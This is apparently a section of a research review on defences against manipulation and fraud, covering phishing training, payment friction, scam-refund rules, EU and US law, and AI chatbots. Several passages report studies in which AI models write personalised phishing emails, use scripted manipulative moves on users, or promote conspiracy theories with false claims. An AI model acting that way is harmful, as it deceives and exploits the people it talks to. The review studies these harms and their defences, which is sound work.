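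Training can also make people less trusting of true information as well as false. In an invented example, a reader rates false headlines at 40 out of 100 for credibility and true ones at 60 before training, and at 30 and 50 afterwards. This would look like a success in a study that measured only false headlines, but she is no better at telling true headlines from false ones and now finds the true ones less credible.

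In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation games and found that players tended to rate both reliable and unreliable news as less reliable. A larger analysis of 33 experiments, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues in 2025, found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more distrustful overall. The larger analysis is stronger evidence on whether training makes people cynical. It is less informative about whether training helps people judge what is true, because in many of these experiments the "unreliable" items were invented posts that used one of the tactics taught, so people could do well by recognising the tactic.

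### Learning what a sender knows about you

Inoculation videos teach everyone the same tactics, but a tailored message depends on something about its recipient. In Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' first experiment, personality feedback helped people detect targeted advertisements. Participants, all British women aged 18 to 40, answered eight questions about how extraverted they were. They then had to spend at least a minute on a page showing how they ranked among 100 people.

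In a second experiment, the researchers removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. People who only read a description of extraversion judged 72% of the advertisements correctly, about the same as people who read a description of an unrelated trait (70%). Those who also answered the questions, but got no feedback, judged 83% correctly. People therefore had to think about how extraverted they were themselves, not just be told which trait advertisers were using.

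Unlike a person scrolling through a feed, the participants knew that every advertisement targeted a personality type, and their training covered the one trait involved. A real sender could target any of dozens of traits without saying which.

The experiments did not measure whether the advertisements became less persuasive. Carrella and colleagues' results suggest that they might not have, since matching kept most of its advantage even when pop-ups showed people which advertisements matched them.

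Smith, Carson and colleagues (2024), in *I Know I'm Being Observed*, showed 127 Facebook users, mostly students, one of three videos and followed their accounts for ten weeks to see what they did. One video told a story about job advertisements that excluded people from certain universities, and explained how to change Facebook's advertising settings. A second added the interests that Facebook had assigned to the viewer. The third, a control, was unrelated. Compared with the control group, the odds of changing any advertising setting were 3.6 times as high after the general video and 6.5 times as high after the personal one. At least half of those who changed a setting in each group did so only after leaving the laboratory, so most were probably not just trying to please the researchers.

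People also became warier of the platform. They reacted to posts about a third less often, and some said they now avoided clicking on advertisements. Changing a setting limits what advertisers can use, but the study did not test whether the remaining advertisements had less influence.

### A hospital's trial of phishing training

Phishing messages pose as legitimate ones to get people to open a link or reveal a password. Employers test their staff with simulated phishing emails, which lets researchers study how people act on a large scale. Someone who clicks the link in a simulated email lands on a page that explains the mistake.

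Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. The hospital randomly divided them into five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month. Employees who clicked saw a training page if they were in one of the first four groups, and only an error message if they were in the fifth. The training was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or based on the email the person had just clicked on.

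Trained employees' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained employees. The choice of email made a much larger difference. A request to reset an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a message about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Training made almost no difference to the click rate for the vacation message, which was 31.0% in the untrained group and 29.9% to 32.0% in the trained groups. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

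Part of the explanation is that few people read the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of visits. Those who completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who started one without finishing. They may have been more careful people to begin with, though those who finished the plain-text version did not have lower odds. The training also reaches few people, because only those who click see it, about one in ten in a typical month.

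The trial measured only what the training pages added to existing precautions, since all the employees, including the untrained group, knew that the hospital ran such tests and had to take a separate security course every year. It therefore doesn't show that phishing training is useless in general. But earlier trials also cast doubt on such training. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which people who received training clicked more often than those who did not. In a smaller follow-up, training worked no better than an email warning of the consequences of failing again, which suggests that much of the training's benefit comes from the reminder.

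*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, a 52% fall in susceptibility over six to eight months of simulated emails with immediate feedback. The fall is hard to interpret on its own, because one email can fool 17 times as many people as another and the later emails may have been easier to recognise.

### Phishing emails written for one person

Simulated emails like the hospital's go to thousands of people, but criminals have long written personal ones too, though only for targets worth the effort. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) had an AI system research each target online and write the email. Of the recipients, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The study had only 101 participants, who had agreed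 to receive "targeted marketing emails" and so had reason to open them. The human experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote one for each person.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. The university regularly trained its staff to recognise phishing. A week before the first email, it told them an exercise was coming and sent links to training material.

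| Email | Number delivered | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24.2% |
| Same for everyone, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Same for everyone, written by humans | 1,918 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the AI-personalised emails because they divide by the number sent. They conclude that personalisation nearly tripled clicks, but the effect was probably smaller. Most people who received a general email had no public information online, so the researchers could not write them a personal one. Among people who did have public information, the general emails drew clicks from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the group, though these groups were small.

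The AI's 10.4% is also likely lower than what attackers could achieve now, because the researchers used small models that ran on their own computer. The AI emails cost about $0.03 each, while the human expert spent seven minutes on each email.

Personal detail can also give an email away. People with the most public information about them clicked least, apparently because the models strayed from the facts when they had more to work with. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when 180 American workers rated AI-written phishing emails tailored to their jobs. Each added layer of detail, up to the name of a colleague and a shared project, made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale. But participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or came through an unusual channel. They knew the emails were fake, so the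 ratings show what seems plausible to people already on guard.

### How long training lasts and how far it carries

Ho and colleagues review studies in which people did better on security quizzes just after training but had lost the gain four to five months later, or one month later in one case. In their own trial, employees who had completed the annual course in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last completed it more than a year earlier. Either the course's effect wore off within weeks or the course never affected what people clicked on.

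Training also has to carry over to attacks that differ from its examples. The human-written general email in Czybik and colleagues' study closely resembled the university's earlier exercises, and 4.1% clicked on it, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% in two exercises in 2024. Staff may have learned to recognise that kind of email, though more of them may also have been on holiday. One in ten still clicked on an email tailored to them.

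Teaching people how to approach any message might carry over better than teaching them a list of warning signs. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 trial by Jensen and colleagues that compared the usual rules for spotting phishing with mindfulness training, which taught people to consider a message's context and hold off judging it. Ten days later, a simulated phishing email asked participants for their university passwords. The mindfulness group fell for it less often than those who had learned more rules or had no training. The trial predates cheap, personalized AI-written emails, which give a careful reader less to notice.

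## Trials of friction, alerts and rules for senders

After training, the person who receives a message still has to remember the lesson and apply it, often when she is tired or in a hurry. Some defences require less effort from her. A bank can delay a payment, software can interrupt a conversation that turns manipulative, and a law can restrict the sender or make someone else pay for the damage.

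### Pausing before sharing

Friction is a deliberate delay, extra step or interruption between an influence attempt and the action it is meant to produce. A pause gives people the time and attention that Wilson and Brekke thought they need to correct a judgement. On Gilbert's account, it also gives a hurried reader the chance to reject a claim she has already accepted. But a pause doesn't show her in which direction the message shifted her judgement or by how much, so it should help most when she already knows enough to catch the mistake.

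Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help*, asked 501 Americans to rate on a six-point scale how likely they would be to share 24 political headlines, half of them false. Some first had to answer the request "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false." Their ratings for false headlines averaged 1.79, against 2.11 in the control group, while ratings for true headlines hardly differed between the groups (2.20 and 2.17). Of those who had to explain, 39% were at least fairly likely to share one or more false headlines, compared with 57% of the control group.

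The effect on false headlines was half as large when people had already seen them in the session (*d* = 0.18, against 0.35 for new ones). Warnings about repeated claims also worked best at first reading. Fazio could not tell whether the pause itself caused the effect, because the question also made people consult what they knew and implied that accuracy mattered.

An accuracy prompt is a lighter version that only reminds people to think about whether things are true. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports a trial by a team at Meta on 33 million Facebook users. For some users, the company replaced an average of 3.2 advertisements over three weeks with such prompts. Among users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the share who did so again in the hour after the first prompt fell by a relative 2.6%.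 About 2.2% of these users would have done so without the prompt, so it stopped roughly one user in 1,750. Over the full three weeks, the researchers found no detectable effect.

A second trial tested repeated prompts on 75,763 Twitter users. Users saw about three prompts a day for at least eight days, drawn from 50 videos so that people wouldn't learn to ignore them. Among active users who had recently shared low-quality content, the proportion who kept doing so fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. The effects were small, but the prompts cost little and don't require fact-checkers to judge individual posts. On Facebook, the prompts did not significantly reduce the sharing of other content.

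Accuracy prompts can only stop people from sharing claims they would doubt if they thought about them, so prompts don't deter someone who sincerely believes a false claim. In a study of 16 countries, prompts reduced the sharing of false claims overall but did not help in countries where more people believed the misinformation, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association.

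WhatsApp added friction for senders in 2019 by limiting them to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that people had already forwarded many times. The company reported a 70% fall in such messages within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). That figure covers both true and false messages, and anyone can still copy a message and send it as new. Poynter (2019) described a Brazilian study that found the earlier limit less effective against hoaxes than hoped. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Break the Chain*, analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups and found the restrictions easy to get round. WhatsApp had left its "forwarded many times" flag off 59% of the duplicates that should have carried it. Such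 limits probably slow casual forwarding much more than organised campaigns.

### Delays and warnings on payments

In an authorised push payment scam, the victim sends the money herself, for example to a seller who doesn't exist. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* recommends slowing suspicious payments so customers can reconsider whether an offer is too good to be true.

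Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested several ways of doing this with 8,958 British adults using a realistic copy of a banking app. Each participant handled three payment requests: a builder's invoice, a second-hand laptop and an overdue tax bill. One was fraudulent and contained clues that it was. Participants earned money for making the legitimate payments and avoiding the fraudulent one.

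| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Legitimate payments completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary app with standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Added buttons to cancel or postpone | 10% | 43% |
| Added buttons and warnings about losses and other people's behaviour | 8% | about 37% |
| Warnings mainly on suspicious payments | No significant change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly on suspicious payments, plus the buttons | 4% | 50% |

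Warnings that played on loss aversion and social norms did much less by themselves. They reduced the share of people who fell for the fraud by 18%, or about four percentage points, and had no effect on the tax scam, where victims were presumably more afraid of the tax office than of losing money. Their benefit also faded within a single session and was no longer significant when the fraudulent request came third, after people had seen the warnings on two other payments. The buttons kept working. Together with targeted warnings, they cut the share of victims from 27% to 5% when the fraud came first and from 18% to 1% when it came third. A button lets a doubtful customer back out easily, without reading anything.

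Security researchers call this fading habituation. *AI Watchdog* cites work showing that people pay less attention to repeated computer warnings, though changing the warnings' appearance slows the decline. In another study it cites, temporarily blocking a risky action worked better, making people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. In a survey reported in Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*, only a third of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. Three quarters doubted that delaying some payments for up to 72 hours, which British banks have been allowed to do since October 2024, would prevent fraud. These doubts are evidence of how customers will receive a delay, but only weak evidence of whether delays work, because people are poor judges of what influences them.

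The rarer fraud is, the more legitimate payments customers abandon for each scam the app stops. In the experiment, one request in three was a scam. If one real payment in 10,000 were a scam and the best version of the app had the same effects, customers would abandon about 3,900 legitimate payments for every scam payment it stopped. That number would fall to 3.5 if the bank used the app only on payments its software already suspected, and one in ten of those was a scam. Akesson and colleagues think their experiment overstates how often customers would abandon legitimate payments, because they had told participants that some requests might be fraudulent. Customers can also usually make an abandoned payment the next day, whereas stolen money often can't be recovered.

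For the same reason, a bank's total of abandoned payments is hard to interpret. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that, over two months, customers of the Australian bank abandoned $48.5 million of payments after it alerted them. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of that would have gone to criminals and how much was legitimate payments that customers dropped or made another way.

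A cooling-off period gives customers time to reconsider after they have made a decision. In the European Union, buyers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, and borrowers have a similar right for most consumer loans. Customers still have to realise that they made a mistake and act on it. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American sellers in 2014 and found that buyers rarely used such rights. Similarly, few of the book shoppers described earlier changed their minds after learning which titles the chatbot had promoted. A rule that cancelled a contract unless the buyer confirmed it a few days later would make the default effect work against the seller, but it would burden every buyer who had been sure the first time.

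### A barking dog beside the chat

Software could monitor a conversation and interrupt only when something looks wrong. *AI Watchdog* tested this with a cartoon dog that appeared beside a chatbot and barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation. The researchers divided 150 Americans into five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used ten manipulative moves at fixed points. For example, it flattered the user, or described one hotel warmly but a better, cheaper one in a single flat sentence.

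| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering |
| --- | --- |
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Alert at the time, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert at the time, with a required written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alert led to significantly different choices from no help. Half of the people in the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw this alert. The researchers had expected the written reply to help most, since it forces people to think, but it added no detectable benefit.

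Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative. Four in five never did, and the flagging rate was not significantly higher with the dog than without it. In the alert groups, people may have seen little point in flagging a message after the dog had barked at it. But those who saw the dismissible alert did not report noticing more manipulation afterwards either (3.12 on a seven-point scale, against 3.51 in the control group). People can apparently resist a push without later describing it as manipulation, so a defence can work without raising awareness as questionnaires measure it.

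With 30 people in each group, the results support only rough conclusions. Judging by the spread of scores, the alert's true effect could be anywhere from about 8 to 28 points, and effects that reach significance in small samples tend to be exaggerated. The written reply may have undone much of the alert's benefit or made no difference, but it is unlikely to have added much. The gap of about six points between the alert and the briefing could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't show that interrupting people works better than preparing them. There was almost no flagging, which rules out a large improvement in recognition but not a small one.

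False alarms are another reason for caution. In the group that did best, each person saw about 13 alerts, about four of them at points where the script called for no manipulation. The researchers did not report whether alerts put people off the chatbot's honest suggestions. People who chose the worse hotel did not have to pay for it, and the trial was too short to show whether people would start ignoring the dog after a month.

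The researchers themselves worry that such a monitor could be misused. It comments on another system's words as the user reads them, so a company with its own interests could use it to steer people. It would also have to read private conversations, which could reveal which users are easiest to influence. The researchers recommend that outsiders audit the monitor and that it run on the user's own device.

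### Instructing the model to be accurate

Restricting the persuading system requires nothing of its audience. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot, which argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the chatbot to lie in most of the experiments, but in one they instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

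| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (0–100 scale) | Change when it argued against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The accuracy instruction made GPT-4o about 60% less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory, but almost as effective as before at arguing against one. The share of clearly false claims in the arguments for a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of those conversations, the chatbot stopped promoting the theory, often because the accurate facts it had started to present were evidence against it.

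Its audience could not have provided this protection themselves. People rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as better informed and more collaborative than the one that argued against them, and no more biased. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, their belief in the theory fell below its starting level. But the researchers made this correction immediately and admitted the deception, and a dishonest sender would do neither.

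The instruction did not remove the effect, because true statements can mislead. A chatbot can choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, so that the listener draws the wrong conclusion. Even in the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's unrestricted conversations, belief in the theory rose by more than ten points. A lender's chatbot that had to be accurate could not invent 4,300 satisfied tradespeople for Marta. But if one customer really paid £90 a week, it could still put that figure beside her £59.

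The accuracy rule was part of the experiment's instructions, so the people who wrote them could have left it out. A rule that the developer built into the model would be harder to avoid. GPT-5.2 came close to having one. When the researchers told it to promote the theories, it complied in only 21% of conversations and mostly argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Among its competitors at the time, 41% of the relevant claims were false for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers can evidently build this restraint into a capable model, but a campaign that wants to lie can choose a different model.

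### Making banks pay for scams

Britain has tried to give companies a stronger financial reason to protect people. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so a bank that lets criminals open accounts now loses money by it.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that the value of these scams in the first year was about 21% below its 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year. The rule cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million. Only 24% of consumers knew that it existed, so it can hardly have worked by making them more careful. Firms said the rule had led them to invest in monitoring, payment holds and customer warnings. They have found it hard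 to refuse refunds to careless customers, but the evaluation found no sign that the promise of a refund had made people less cautious.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics points out that fraud fell most at the firms with the highest earlier rates, which had the most to lose. At the five firms with the highest rates of receiving stolen money, the rate fell by between 52% and 94%. That pattern fits the explanation that the rule reduced fraud, though unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own. Some fraud may have moved to payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years.

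UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports a 19% rise in these scams in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happens, and victims of investment fraud can take more than a year to report it. The association also argues that most scams begin online or by phone, and that technology and telecoms companies should do more. Britain's Online Safety Act will require large platforms to deal with fraudulent advertisements, but Ramsey writes in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that enforcement of this requirement will not start before 2027.

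### What the law required in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct ban on manipulation. Article 5, in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. This ban applies only if the system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

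The subliminal part covers a method that has barely worked in experiments, but the rest is much broader. The Act's preamble recognises that people may be aware of a technique and still be unable to resist it, so a company can't rely on a notice alone as a defence. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a company can breach the Act without intending harm, if its system has that effect. One of their examples, close to Marta's case, is an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor areas who are desperate for money. The guidelines still allow ordinary persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's choices.

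Article 50 of the same Act applies from August 2026 and requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In experiments, labels of this kind have had almost no effect on persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* argues for also disclosing the sender's intent, which halved the persuasive effect. It suggests Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising as a model. That regulation has applied in full since October 2025 and requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and, if personal data was used to decide who would see them, to explain the main criteria. It does not cover chatbots.

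The regulation also limits online political advertisers to personal data that people have provided and explicitly agreed to let them use for this purpose, and it bans profiling by sensitive characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU, with Meta calling the requirements unworkable. This removed far more than targeted messages, and small parties lost a cheap way to reach voters. Anyone could still use ordinary posts and chatbots for promotion. The data limits probably protected people's privacy more than their opinions, since tailoring messages by party or age has added little persuasive effect in most political experiments.

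Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through their interfaces, for instance by making a service harder to leave than to join. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because its paid blue tick misled users about which accounts it had verified. The article excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, and ordinary shops and many chatbots fall outside it. The Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to fill some of these gaps, covering dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the proposal will have no legal force until the Parliament and the member states adopt it.

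The United States has no general law against manipulative AI. The Federal Trade Commission relies on its power over unfair and deceptive practices and on a 2010 law about online subscriptions, which it used against Amazon. In July 2025, an appeals court struck down the agency's broader rule requiring companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, because the agency had skipped a required step. Since 2019, California has banned bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote. A newer Californian law requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. This is one of the few legal requirements for friction in a conversation.

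The table sorts these rules by how much they leave to the person they protect.

| Rule | What it requires of the sender or company | What the person still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Reveal that a chatbot is an AI | Work out what that means for the advice |
| Regulation 2024/900, notices | Name the sponsor and explain the targeting | Read the notice and discount the message |
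| Cooling-off rights | Accept a cancellation | Realise the mistake in time and cancel |
| Regulation 2024/900, data limits | Get consent before targeting | Refuse consent when asked |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Avoid manipulative design | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Avoid harmful manipulation | Nothing |
| British refund rule | Repay most victims | Report the scam |

The limits on data use protect people less automatically than they seem to, because companies obtain consent through screens, and studies of dark patterns show how effectively a screen's design can steer people to agree.

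### Speech, freedom of choice and proof

Rules that require nothing of the audience give more power to whoever enforces them. A government that could punish inaccurate persuasion would have to decide what is accurate, and officials have dismissed some claims that turned out to be true. American courts strongly protect political speech, even when it is false, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content for that reason. The objection is weaker for rules against false deadlines and invented customers, since most countries have punished lies in trade for decades. It is also weaker when a company chooses to make its own model accurate, though a handful of developers would then decide which arguments billions of people can hear.

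Critics of friction object that adults should be free to make their own mistakes. A cancel button or an alert that can be dismissed leaves the decision with the customer, but a 72-hour hold takes it away, even from someone who is in no danger and needs to pay a deposit today. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* argues that nudges may work much less well than their supporters believed. If so, gentle measures threaten freedom less than critics fear, but they also protect people less. That leaves a choice between weak measures that few would object to and stronger ones that need justification, such as holding payments that are very likely to be fraudulent.

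The hardest part of applying Article 5 is proving that manipulation happened. The test is whether someone made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and Marta might have taken the loan without the countdown. Experiments show only average effects, and people's own testimony helps little because many sincerely deny that a message influenced them even when it did.

The company usually has the best evidence. A lender that sends Marta a shorter countdown because it has worked on similar people has already compared it with a longer one, and its records would show how many more people borrowed and how many later failed to repay. A regulator with access to those tests could judge the countdown's effect without asking Marta what changed her mind.
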